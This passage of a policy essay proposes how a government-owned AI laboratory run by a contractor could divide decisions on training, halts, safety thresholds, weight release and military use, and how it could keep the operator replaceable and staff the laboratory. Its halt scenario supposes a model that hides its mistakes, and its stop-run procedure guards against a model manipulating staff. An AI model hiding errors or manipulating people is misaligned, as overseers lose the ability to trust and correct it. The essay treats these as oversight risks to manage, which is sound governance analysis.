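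| Strict | 95 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 |

The strict setting stops 35 more attackers but turns away 1,782 more legitimate users, or about 51 for each attacker. Engineers can measure these numbers, but their training does not qualify them to judge whether the tradeoff is worth it.

Whoever designs the test for a **safety threshold** can decide whether a model crosses it, even though such thresholds look more like an engineering matter. The government could require extra protection for a model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, but the result would also depend on how many attempts the testers allow. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing each task on a single attempt would complete about 10 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 65 percent with ten independent attempts at each. It would cross the threshold only in the second test.

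**Release.** If the laboratory offers a model through a website, it can change the model's refusal behavior or turn the model off. If it publishes the weights, other people can remove the refusals with further training, and the laboratory cannot take the weights back. The choice between the two decides whether the government keeps any control over the model, though an engineer might see it as a choice about how to distribute a product.

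In all four examples, the operator can estimate the consequences of each option, but the government should choose the option. The estimates may depend on a policy choice, such as the number of attempts, so officials should approve the test method as well as the passing score. The operator can then choose its own training methods, as long as the finished model meets the written rules. This preserves much of the original bargain, though officials would need to understand AI much better than they need to understand physics to order a warhead.

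### Who decides what at the example laboratory

The table below divides seven decisions among four main parties. The laboratory director works for the operator, and the site manager is the department's senior official at the laboratory. The Secretary of Energy makes the decisions with the widest effects. The safety board, an idea adapted from Hastings-Woodhouse, is a group of independent technical experts.

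| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run at a new scale | Laboratory director | Site manager | Safety board | 10 working days |
| Stop a training run | Any technical employee or the government | Whoever orders the stop, for an hour; the director or site manager, for up to a day; then the safety board | Nobody during the first hour | Minutes |
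| Set safety thresholds | The laboratory's risk team | Secretary | Safety board, if the change loosens a threshold | 60 days |
| Shape the model's behavior | The operator's researchers | Site manager for the written rules, director for the training methods | Safety board, if a rule affects dangerous abilities | 30 days, or 2 for an urgent repair |
| Release weights | Director or a federal agency | Secretary | Safety board | 90 days |
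| Permit a military use | Defense Department | Secretary | Safety board, on reliability only, unless the President overrides it | 30 days, or 48 hours in an emergency |
| Publish research | The researchers | Director | Site manager, over classified or dangerous details | 20 working days |

The company can propose most of the laboratory's work, choose its methods, stop a run for a day and argue its case to the board, but it has no veto. A veto over releases or military uses would let it make government policy, which a management and operating contractor may not do.

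Congress would have to pass a law to make the safety board's vetoes binding. Otherwise a Secretary who had agreed to respect them could later overrule the board. The closest existing body is probably the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the department must answer but can reject. Galvin's task force thought that even with this limit the board had too much influence, because the board did not weigh costs against benefits. An AI board with vetoes would be much more powerful, so it should have strict deadlines and no role in routine work.

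**Starting a run.** The director could approve small experiments alone. The contract would have to say when a run counts as a new scale, and the companies' own rules for repeating safety tests offer a guide. In 2025 OpenAI repeated its tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic did so at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If the laboratory's effective compute grew 16-fold, OpenAI's rule would produce four reviews, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one. Doubling is a sensible rule for a new laboratory. The director should request approval while the previous run is still going, so that the chips do not sit idle.

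**Stopping a run.** Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff stop a run, just as workers can stop a Toyota production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order and would not otherwise interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who ordered the stop would have an hour to justify it, and more senior people would have to approve a longer stop. A malicious employee could abuse this power, but the cost would be limited. An hour of the laboratory's compute costs about $700,000. If each of the 200 researchers from the AI company stopped all the chips for an hour once a year without good reason, the cost would be about $140 million, or roughly 2 percent of the compute budget.

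If the site manager does not answer a request to publish research within 20 working days, the researchers should be free to publish. Scientists care about publishing, and an official who is unsure what to do will often do nothing. An unanswered request to release model weights should count as refused, because nobody can undo a release.

### The operator thinks a model is unsafe and the sponsor orders its use

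Suppose the Defense Department wants the laboratory's network defense model to shut down military computers under attack without human approval. The Secretary supports the request. The laboratory's safety threshold for this kind of use is a 1 percent rate of wrong shutdowns, but the model shut down the wrong computer three times in 200 tests, or 1.5 percent. The operator says the model is unsafe.

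The director sends the test results to the safety board, which has 48 hours to decide in an emergency. The Defense Department could reasonably object that 200 tests are too few. With three errors in 200, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 4.3 percent, so the model might meet the 1 percent threshold. The board should order more tests, which the laboratory could probably run within a day. If the error rate stays above the threshold, the board vetoes the use.

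The Secretary might then want to raise the threshold to 2 percent. That decision takes up to 60 days and the board can veto it, so the Secretary cannot loosen a safety rule just because a model has failed it. In a real emergency, the President could override the board in writing and notify Congress. Someone needs that power because a wrong shutdown may be less harmful than a successful attack, and voters can hold a president responsible for the choice. A law that let a board block a military operation could also face a constitutional challenge.

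Because the government owns the weights, it could use the model after an override even if the operator objected. The operator would have to hand over working files and instructions, and could not retrain the model to refuse. Individual engineers should be able to decline the work without losing their jobs, and the department should have its own people ready to replace them. The government should also pay for any harm from a risk the operator had reported, since the operator did its job by reporting it.

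Employees may think a model is unsafe even when their director does not. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sends technical disagreements to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. At the AI laboratory, a representative could present the employee's case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

The process is different if the operator thinks a use is wrong but doesn't doubt the model's reliability. If the Defense Department wanted a model for surveillance, the safety board would not judge whether that was ethical. The operator could refuse an illegal order but could not block a lawful one. A company that cannot accept this should ask for written exclusions before it signs, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. If the government agrees to exclude a use, the exclusion is government policy rather than a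 company veto.

### The sponsor wants a halt and the operator says rivals will pass it

Suppose the laboratory is halfway through a $2 billion training run when government testers find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. The site manager orders a halt. The director replies that the problem is common, that the staff can fix it after training, and that a month's delay would let other developers get ahead.

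The operator cannot overrule the halt. The site manager can keep it in place for a day, and then the safety board decides whether to extend it. Before the run can continue, the laboratory must give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse would require more than a simple majority of the board to restart training, because a mistake could be irreversible.

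The Secretary, not the safety board, should answer the director's argument about rivals. If the board weighs competition, it may accept a risk that it would otherwise reject. The director is also a poor judge of the rivals' progress, since one of them is the director's parent company. The parent might want the run to continue in order to learn from it, or might be happy to see the government's model fall behind, so officials should get their estimate of that progress from someone else.

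Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government could set strict limits on its own project without worrying that less careful companies would overtake it. This is true only if the government stops or absorbs the other projects. Every company could still train models alongside the example laboratory, so halting training there would not slow anyone else. The halt would still prevent the laboratory from building a dangerous model of its own, and the laboratory could use its chips for other work in the meantime.

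More seriously, nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that researchers cannot yet produce full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. It is unclear how long the missing research would take, so a halt under a strict rule could last for years. To prevent a long halt from effectively closing the laboratory without anyone having decided to close it, the department should decide before the first run what evidence would be enough to restart a halted run, and the Secretary should report to Congress on any halt longer than 30 days.

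Some halts will have nothing to do with safety. The President might stop a run during negotiations with China, for example. The safety board has no expertise in diplomacy, so the White House should have to renew such a halt in writing every week. The White House should not be able to use the same power to restart a run that the board stopped for safety reasons.

### Signs of too much and too little direction

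If officials direct the operator too closely, the laboratory will be slow and good researchers will leave. Galvin's task force heard that staff worried more about keeping their jobs than doing them, and that good people were leaving. AI researchers could leave more easily than most weapons scientists, because several companies would hire them within weeks. The department should track how many hours chips sit idle pending approval, how much time researchers spend answering officials, and why departing staff say they are leaving. It should also count how often its reviews change anything. If officials approve 300 requests in a year and alter none, most of those reviews are probably unnecessary.

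300 unaltered approvals could also mean that the officials do not understand what they are signing, in which case the operator is making policy. To check, an outside expert could pick ten of the approvals and ask the officials to explain the main risk in each. There are other signs of too little direction, such as the model's refusals changing without a new written rule, or officials first hearing about a project when the operator asks for more money to finish it.

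The department can give the operator more or less authority as it learns how the operator behaves. The 2015 commission proposed that each laboratory and the department agree on a yearly plan of fewer than ten pages, and that the laboratory then be free to carry it out. A laboratory would gain authority if it performed well and lose authority if it hid problems. The commission wanted to penalize only the laboratory at fault, so that one operator's mistake did not lead to a new rule for everyone.

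Relations between NNSA and its operators have improved since the 2014 review, although the National Academies' *Report 2 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2018) found continuing concerns as well as progress. For the example laboratory, the department should review every run at a new scale during the first year. If the operator reports its problems promptly, the department could then require a review at every fourfold increase in effective compute instead of every doubling, which would halve the number of reviews. The department should keep the decisions on thresholds, weights and military uses however well the operator performs.

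## Keeping the operator replaceable

An operator will follow these rules more carefully if it could lose the laboratory for breaking them. Withholding the yearly fee would cost an AI company less than a day's revenue, so the sponsor's final sanction is to replace the operator. The danger is lock-in, where changing operators costs so much that the sponsor puts up with a bad one.

If a change of operator left half of the example laboratory's compute idle for eight months, it would waste $2 billion of the $6 billion the laboratory spends on compute each year. The current operator could then waste almost $400 million a year over the next five-year contract, and replacing it would still not save money. If preparation cut the disruption to two months, that figure would fall to about $100 million a year.

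### Why replacement works at existing laboratories

At Sandia and Los Alamos, a new company took over the management while the site, equipment, records and most of the staff stayed. This makes the government's threat to replace an operator believable. The company running Los Alamos lost its contract after the 2014 waste accident.

Britain made a similar change in 2021 at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and builds its nuclear warheads. Contractors had run AWE since 1993, and the last of them, AWE Management Ltd, won a 25-year contract in 1999 (Wallace, 2020). Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of the contractor, and the engineering company Jacobs and the outsourcing company Serco owned the rest.

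The Ministry of Defence owned the sites. The consortium's subsidiary, AWE plc, employed the staff and held the nuclear licences. The consortium owned AWE plc's ordinary shares, but the ministry kept a special share that gave it some control, according to *AWE renationalisation "is not a magic bullet"* by Salisbury CND, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

The ministry wanted more direct control, and AWE had performed badly on construction. Mensa, a new warhead assembly plant, ran £1.07 billion, or 146 percent, over budget, according to the defense publisher Janes. It was also more than six years late. Civil Service World's *MoD rapped for delays and huge cost over-runs at nuclear sites* reports that auditors thought relying on monopoly site operators had weakened the ministry's bargaining position. The ministry was partly to blame because it let work start before the requirements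 and design were settled. According to a UK parliamentary committee, the ministry also accepted that its own poor contracting had made it hard to give contractors good incentives.

The ministry gave notice on November 2, 2020 and took over eight months later, on July 1, 2021. It used a clause that let it end the contract without proving a breach (Lovegrove, 2020). A defence minister told Parliament that ending the contract would incur no penalty and that fee and profit payments would stop (Quin, 2020, in *AWE*).

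AWE plc kept its workforce, licences and chief executive, while the ministry replaced most of the board. Managers paused some internal reforms to keep the work stable, according to AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2023). The ministry paid £63 million toward a pension deficit in the first nine months, although the old contract had also covered pension costs.

The results so far are mixed. In March 2025 the nuclear regulator returned AWE's main site to routine supervision after more than ten years of closer attention. But AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) shows that the company scored 63 percent on delivering its orders that year, against a target of 85 percent, and its equipment was available only 62 percent of the time. Revenue had more than doubled since 2020, to £2.15 billion, but mainly because the government was investing in new facilities and a new warhead. *No Go for GOCO*,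 from the British defense research institute RUSI, had warned that public ownership would not guarantee improvement, because the ministry had lost much of its nuclear expertise.

The change was fairly easy because the ministry replaced the owner of AWE plc and kept the company. AWE's directors wrote in the 2023 report that replacing AWE plc as operator would require lengthy regulatory processes. The consortium also had few secrets to withhold, since the ministry generally owns the intellectual property from nuclear work.

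### What an AI company would take with it

Lockheed Martin had no warhead program of its own to supply methods to AWE's scientists. An AI company, by contrast, would bring its own methods to the laboratory. If it were replaced, it would keep those methods and go on improving them. The government would have only the version the laboratory last received, and even that only if the company's partners had no claim on it.

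Many of the people who understood those methods would leave too. The 200 researchers on loan to the example laboratory have jobs and shares at the parent company, so they would return there if it lost the contract. The thousands of other staff could keep the buildings and chips running but might not be able to plan the next training run.

The laboratory's software may also depend on the parent, which could own the programs that prepare data, schedule training and test models, as well as the AI that writes much of the code. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an early 2026 essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, mentions reports that xAI's staff used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. A departing operator could also cut off the laboratory's access to its tools unless the contract prevented it.

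Finally, the model would become outdated during the handover. A warhead design stays useful for decades, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a laboratory that made no progress during an eight-month handover like AWE's would fall roughly nine points further behind the best model.

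### Whether frontier skill can change hands

jhallard gives the strongest reasons to think that a new operator could not simply pick up the work. The argument is that frontier skill is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to write it down. Companies have no reliable recipe for a better model. Researchers choose settings under time pressure, partly by instinct, and sometimes get an excellent result that nobody can explain. When a large run disappoints, finding out why can take a painstaking investigation by people who know the system.

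The skill is also fragile, according to jhallard, because it depends on particular people working well together. In the essay's imagined scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the work takes twice as long. Three or four important researchers then resign within a month. Managers have to reorganize their teams, which slows unrelated work. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

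The scenario involves coercion, whereas an operator that signed a contract voluntarily would not provoke the same resentment. But the end of a contract could have similar effects, because researchers who expect to leave in six months have little reason to start a difficult project or train their successors.

Researchers often change companies and take their skill with them. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, as jhallard acknowledges. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and caught up with their old employer, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI this year. The companies also frequently overtake one another, which would be unlikely if each depended on secrets that could not move between companies.

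This reply shows that frontier skill can move between organizations, but not that it will move to a government laboratory when the sponsor needs it. Anthropic's founders chose to leave together and chose their colleagues. jhallard's counterexample is Meta, which hired leading researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still did not rejoin the leaders. Meta has since released Muse Wonder, which scored 44 on an index where Fable 5.2 scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Artificial Analysis did not score the more capable Muse Wonder Full, so Meta may be closer to the leaders than these scores suggest.

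Because documents alone will not be enough, a new operator should bring a team that has already trained a frontier model together, and the sponsor should try to keep some of the old team for several months.

jhallard also sees a way in which the problem could shrink. If AI takes over more of the research, a company will depend on fewer irreplaceable people. That would help the government only if it could keep using the AI that did the research. Otherwise the laboratory would depend on the operator's software instead of its staff.

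### How many companies could take over

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now clearly qualify to run a frontier laboratory. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the two best scores on Epoch AI's index and are roughly tied. Google qualifies because of Gemini 4. The index is an imperfect guide, because Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra when Epoch AI graded both on tasks from its own work.

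At the recent rate of progress, a model 6 months behind the best would score about 7 points lower, and one 12 months behind would score about 14 lower. The sponsor would have more choice if it accepted such a model. The numbers below are judgments, because no benchmark measures whether a company could run a government laboratory.

| Model the sponsor would accept | Plausible bidders | Number |
|---|---|---|
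| The best available | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Six months behind | Those three, perhaps Meta and xAI | 3 to 5 |
| Twelve months behind | All five, perhaps Microsoft and Amazon | 5 to 7 |
| One built on published weights | Those companies, and nonprofits, universities or existing laboratory operators that hire enough AI engineers | 10 or more |

Companies just behind the leaders may not keep competing. In *The Moonshot*, a 2026 essay on how smaller countries could compete in AI, Leicht argues that such companies see little business case for being second-best, and cites the fact that xAI rents compute to Anthropic.

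Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, would widen the choice of operators most. Schneier and Sanders estimate that they are only a few months behind the frontier. But many of the best are Chinese, and a sponsor defending military networks might not trust a model whose training it could not inspect. The government's own latest model would be a safer starting point. If the laboratory had trained a frontier model a year earlier, a weaker company could improve that model instead of building an equally good one from scratch.

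The sponsor also needs these companies to want the job. Suppose each capable company has an even chance of bidding, independently of the others. The chance that at least two bid is then 50 percent with three capable companies and 81 percent with five. If the current operator seeks to renew its contract, the chance that at least one rival bids is 75 percent with two capable rivals and 94 percent with four. If the laboratory supplied the military, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic might leave only two frontier companies to choose from, so a single refusal could end the competition.

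### A competition that ended with one bidder

In 2013, Britain's Ministry of Defence began a competition for a contractor to run Defence Equipment and Support, the organization that buys and maintains military equipment. There were three bidders at the start, but only one remained when the competition ended. Defence Equipment and Support had about 16,000 permanent staff and lacked people with commercial and engineering skills, partly because it could not pay market salaries.

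The ministry considered 14 ways to reform it and chose the government-owned, contractor-operated model, which had the largest potential benefits and the most risk. The contract would have run for nine and a half years and covered £100 billion of spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Reforming defence acquisition* (2015). No single company had all the necessary skills, so companies had to bid in groups, which limited the competition from the start.

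One group withdrew in August 2013 because a member was busy with another ministry program. A second left in November, partly because the ministry's business data were too poor to base a bid on. The ministry had also changed the deal three weeks before inviting bids. Bidders had expected a basic fee plus a bonus, but they would now earn their fee only from savings, and they could not check the cost forecasts used to calculate those savings.

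An earlier review advised the ministry to reconsider the scheme if only one bidder remained (Ross, 2013, in *DE&S GoCo competition on its last legs as bidder withdraws*). The remaining group, led by Bechtel, submitted a credible bid, but the defence secretary stopped the competition in December because the risks of going ahead with one bidder were "too great to be acceptable" (Hammond, in *Defence procurement*).

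City A.M.'s *Government in U-turn on MoD outsource plan* put the cost of the abandoned scheme at £7.4 million. The wider reform program had cost £33 million over two and a half years, mostly for contractors and advisers, according to the National Audit Office.

The ministry had planned an in-house alternative in case the competition failed, but reviewers had warned that it was short of resources, and officials never finished it. Instead, they made the organization a separate trading body within the ministry, with more freedom over pay. The auditors thought this could achieve many of the same benefits, although the ministry had not yet shown that it was good value. The new body expected to pay private companies about £250 million over three and a half years for management help.

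The Energy Department could avoid the late change and the poor data by publishing the laboratory's costs and fee terms months before it asks for bids. It cannot create more frontier companies, so it also needs an alternative ready in case only one bids.

### Contract terms that keep the choice open

The laboratory should be a separate company, like AWE plc, that employs everyone except the researchers on loan from the parent company. A new operator could then take over the laboratory without rehiring thousands of people. The contract should also let the laboratory hire any borrowed researcher who wants to stay, without the parent's consent. To test whether the laboratory can work without the borrowed researchers, the department could send all 200 away for two weeks and ask the remaining staff to restart an interrupted training run. If the staff could not, the department should assign permanent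 employees to work beside the researchers whose help they needed.

**Code and weights.** The government should have the weights, a licence that covers later operators, and everything needed to run the training code, including data, test software and passwords. It can test this by copying the system to computers with no connection to the parent company and training a small model there. Any program that fails to start depends on the parent company in a way the lawyers missed. Staff should spend part of each year working with another company's coding model, or the laboratory's own, so that a departing operator cannot leave them without one.

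**Documentation.** To test whether outsiders can follow the written instructions, a team from another national laboratory could use them once a year to train a model at 1 percent of the cost of a full run, or about $20 million. The team should not ask the original researchers for help until it has finished. It should also try to find the cause of a fault deliberately introduced into a run, because jhallard's account suggests that experience matters most in this kind of work. Failure would be a clear warning, though success with a small model would not prove that the team could manage a large one.

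The department could give a second AI company a tenth of the laboratory's work, worth about $1 billion a year, such as training a smaller model for one field of science. That company's staff would already have clearances and know the site, so they could take over the laboratory more quickly than a newcomer. But the two companies would have to protect their methods from each other, the laboratory would need more managers, and the best researchers would be divided between two teams. To check that the second company could replace the main operator, the department should test whether it can take over one of the main operator's smaller projects within a month.

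Every year the operator should rehearse a handover by giving another team a tenth of the chips for a month, which would use about $50 million of compute. The department should measure how long the team takes to reach 90 percent of the operator's normal pace. The operator could make the exercise look easy by choosing simple work, so the department should choose the work. It should also announce the date only a few days ahead.

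The contract should also reward cooperation when it ends. When Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority ended a contract for the Magnox nuclear sites early, it agreed to pay the operator about £20 million, partly to encourage a smooth transition and partly to avoid further legal trouble (National Audit Office's *Terminating the Magnox contract*). At the AI laboratory, the department should pay a bonus of perhaps $500,000 directly to each borrowed researcher who stays until the new operator has completed a training run.

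The documentation test and the rehearsal would cost about $70 million a year. If managing a second operator added $100 million, the total would be $170 million, or 1.7 percent of the laboratory's budget. This spending would be worthwhile if it cut the disruption from eight months to two, because the amount the operator could waste without being replaced would fall by about $300 million a year.

None of these terms would help if every other company refused to bid. The contract should therefore let the department transfer the laboratory company to a temporary owner for a nominal price, appoint a new board and keep the staff. The department would need authority from Congress to own the company itself, but a nonprofit that already runs a national laboratory could hold it for a year or two. The nonprofit might fall behind the frontier, but it could keep the existing models running while the department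 looked for another operator or hired its own researchers.

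## Staffing the laboratory without the AI companies

The department might prefer to hire its own researchers from the start, not just when no AI company bids. An operator with no models to sell would avoid most of the conflicts of interest that an AI company brings. The usual objection is that only the existing companies can do the work.

### The people and chips a frontier model needs

AI companies rarely say how many people work on a model, but the credits in their technical reports give a rough idea. Meta listed about 200 core contributors and 300 others for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 people for the model it released that December. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees by the end of 2025, but many of them sold or supported its products.

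Research also makes up a small share of the companies' vacancies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research accounted for 7 percent of OpenAI's vacancies in March and 12 percent of Anthropic's, while sales and related work accounted for 28 and 31 percent. OpenAI had 21 vacancies in chip development, which were 3 percent of its total. This implies about 700 vacancies overall, about 50 of them in research. Researchers may be a larger share of existing staff, since vacancies only show which jobs a company is trying to fill.

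A government laboratory could do without salespeople, but it would need some of the engineers the companies count as sales staff, because they help customers use a model and federal agencies would want the same help. The vacancies also include less obvious jobs, such as building simulated tasks for a model to practice on and supervising the outside firms that design data centers.

The table gives a rough estimate for the example laboratory. The numbers are judgments and exclude the people who run the buildings, guard the site and keep the accounts.

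| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Designing training methods and running experiments | 200 |
| Writing and maintaining the training software | 150 |
| Preparing data and practice tasks | 100 |
| Testing models and making them safer | 100 |
| Running finished models for agencies | 100 |
| Protecting the weights and networks | 50 |
| **Total** | **700** |

Most of these 700 people could come from universities, cloud companies or the existing national laboratories. Much of the software for training models is free to use, so they would not have to write it all themselves. It would be harder to find perhaps 50 people who have already led part of a frontier training run.

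Compute is easier to buy. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had that of over 1 million. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the laboratory's $6 billion a year for compute would pay for about 340,000, a fifth of OpenAI's total. That is enough for a frontier training run, but it leaves much less for experiments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter of 2026, which would cover the laboratory's compute for ten months.

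The laboratory would have the same compute budget whoever ran it, so the choice of operator depends mainly on the people each one could hire.

### What the government can pay

New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers receive five times the limit or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The table converts those multiples to dollars using the 2025 limit of $195,200.

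| Employer | Pay per person |
|---|---|
| Federal agency, most employees | At most $195,200 in 2025, and about $197,000 in 2026 |
| Government laboratory under contract | At most $671,000 reimbursed in 2025 |
| AI company, new PhD | About $390,000 |
| AI company, senior researcher | About $1 million or more |

These multiples may be too low for the best researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, and Meta has offered a few people tens of millions.

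A contractor can avoid several of the government's hiring problems. It doesn't have to follow the civil service's procedures for advertising jobs and ranking applicants, which can take months. It can also pay more than the federal limit. It is generally a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect companies whose shares they own, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that share ownership complicates government employment for top researchers. That law doesn't cover a contractor's employees, although the laboratory's own conflict-of-interest clauses would still apply to them.

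The $671,000 limit applies only to what the government reimburses, so an operator could pay more by adding money from its fee or from donors. Agencies can also make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, and frontier AI researchers are an obvious case.

None of this gives a researcher shares in a growing company. A nonprofit or university has no shares to offer, and under federal cost rules the government does not reimburse pay that depends on a company's share price. An employee who held $2 million of Anthropic's shares at the offering price gained about $340,000 on the first day of trading, well over a year's pay at the federal limit. Shares can also fall, but researchers who have watched colleagues become rich may give that risk little weight.

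The laboratory could offer cash instead. Paying each of the 200 researchers an extra $1.5 million a year would cost $300 million, or 3 percent of the budget. That is less than the $500 million fee the department might have to offer an AI company. The department can afford to match ordinary pay at the AI companies, but it would need to use its power to make exceptions very freely or ask Congress for a broader power. Congress might not like a national laboratory where hundreds of people earn far more than the president.

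In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Lockwood argued that money alone will not stop the government from losing AI experts to companies, and that it must also offer a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Lockwood works in the AI infrastructure business and favors partnerships with that industry, but the argument is supported by the fact that Meta has failed to catch up with the leading AI companies despite its high pay.

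### Other organizations that could run it

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). It argues that an FFRDC can recruit from the same pool of people as industry, without following federal hiring rules, and can offer researchers the freedom to study basic questions and publish the answers, which companies often do not. It also notes that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite much lower salaries.

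This is a good argument for the proposed laboratory, which would mainly test models, develop standards and advise on export controls. Its researchers would experiment on models that other people had trained, and perhaps train small ones themselves. A prototype would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

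The argument is weaker for the example laboratory. Its researchers could publish some of their work, but the government would want to keep its best training methods secret, so the freedom to publish would attract fewer people. The Software Engineering Institute has about as many people as the training team estimated above, but its budget is only about $186,000 a person, including offices and computers. A frontier laboratory could not hire the people it needs with that much money per person.

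An established laboratory manager, such as Battelle or the University of California, knows how to handle classified work and government accounts. It could easily take on the laboratory's buildings, security and administration. But it would have to recruit nearly all of the 50 experienced people from AI companies, and it might have trouble judging which of them were good.

Universities have a similar problem, since the companies have hired many of their best AI researchers. Schneier and Sanders mention the possibility of turning OpenAI and Anthropic into university research centers, which would bring those researchers back, but the companies would have to fail first. A university that simply won the contract would have to persuade the researchers to return one at a time.

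A new nonprofit could set its own pay and culture, but it would have no record for a contracting officer to examine, so the department would have to judge its founders. Nonprofits can train capable models, as the AI institute Ai2 has done. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science. The award was large for a nonprofit, but it would cover less than six days of the example laboratory's spending.

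Any new FFRDC would also take time to set up, usually 12 to 18 months according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Commerce Department, for example, announced its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and chose an operator in September 2014. At the recent rate of progress, the best models would gain 14 to 21 points on Epoch AI's index over 12 to 18 months. An AI company would also have to wait for the contract, but its researchers would keep training commercial models in the meantime.

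Direct government employment would best solve the problem of divided loyalty, and federal employees can make policy decisions that a contractor cannot. But it would make recruiting hardest. The government's Tech Force program, which began in December 2025, offered about 1,000 technologists roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year for terms of up to two years. Those salaries may attract good early-career software engineers, but few people who have led a frontier training run. The department should directly employ the testers and officials who supervise the operator, since it needs them whoever runs the laboratory.

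The laboratory could also hire individual researchers away from the AI companies, since experienced ones do leave. The forecasting company FutureSearch points to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now leads Safe Superintelligence. It also confirmed that around five to nine people at another new company, Thinking Machines Lab, had held senior positions at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A group that size could lead a government team. But these people left to found companies in which they own shares, so the government would compete with that opportunity as well as with their old employers.

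Borrowing researchers from the AI companies would be cheaper, because the companies would keep paying them and they would keep their company shares. The usual federal exchange program covers universities and nonprofits but not companies, so the laboratory's contractor would have to arrange the loans. The borrowed researchers would have the same divided loyalties as an AI company's staff, and the department would have no operating contract to enforce against their company. A few borrowed specialists could help solve a particular problem, but the laboratory should not depend on them for its main training runs.

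The most promising of these options is probably a new nonprofit that an established laboratory manager helps to run. It should bid with a team of perhaps 50 experienced people who have already agreed to join, and the department should approve their pay before awarding the contract.

### What public teams have built

Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI laboratories. All three have trained models from scratch, though on a small scale.

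Training Switzerland's largest Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Apertus figure assumes that training a model of the usual kind takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's weights) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

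| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Compute compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Late 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 0.2% |
| ALIA-40b (Spain) | January 2025 | 40 billion | About 9 trillion | 10% |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 30% |

By this measure, Apertus had not reached the frontier of two and a half years earlier. The measure exaggerates the gap, because developers have learned to get more from the same compute. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, which were behind the best commercial models when they came out, so a gap of about two years is a reasonable estimate. The Spanish model was probably at least as far behind.

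These projects were also very cheap. The main Apertus training run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. A similar calculation gives about $4 million for the Spanish model. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. The Apertus technical report lists roughly 100 authors, many of them academics with other work. Singapore gave 70 million Singapore dollars (about US$52 million) to its whole language model program, which did more than train this one model.

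The example laboratory's $2 billion training run would cost more than 160 times as much as the Swiss run, so the gap in quality is weak evidence that public teams lack skill. The Swiss team kept a training run going on as many as 4,096 chips, an engineering achievement. But no public team has yet shown that it can manage a run on hundreds of thousands of chips, where equipment fails constantly and a wrong setting can waste months.

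Singapore later changed its approach. Its newer SEA-LION models start from weights that Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have published, and the team trains them further on Southeast Asian languages. A laboratory without frontier experience could begin the same way, as long as it trusted the original developer.

The Energy Department's own work is harder to judge. Before the Genesis Mission, its Argonne National Laboratory trained AuroraGPT, a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Apertus. Under Genesis, a team from several laboratories is supposed to deliver "powerful AI models and tools" for science. The White House plans include models of rare childhood cancers and models that detect disease early in veterans. Neither source gives a size, cost or number of staff for these models. They may be very useful, because the department has scientific data that no company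 has. But a good cancer model would not show that the department could train a general-purpose frontier model.

### Whether AI could do the missing researchers' work

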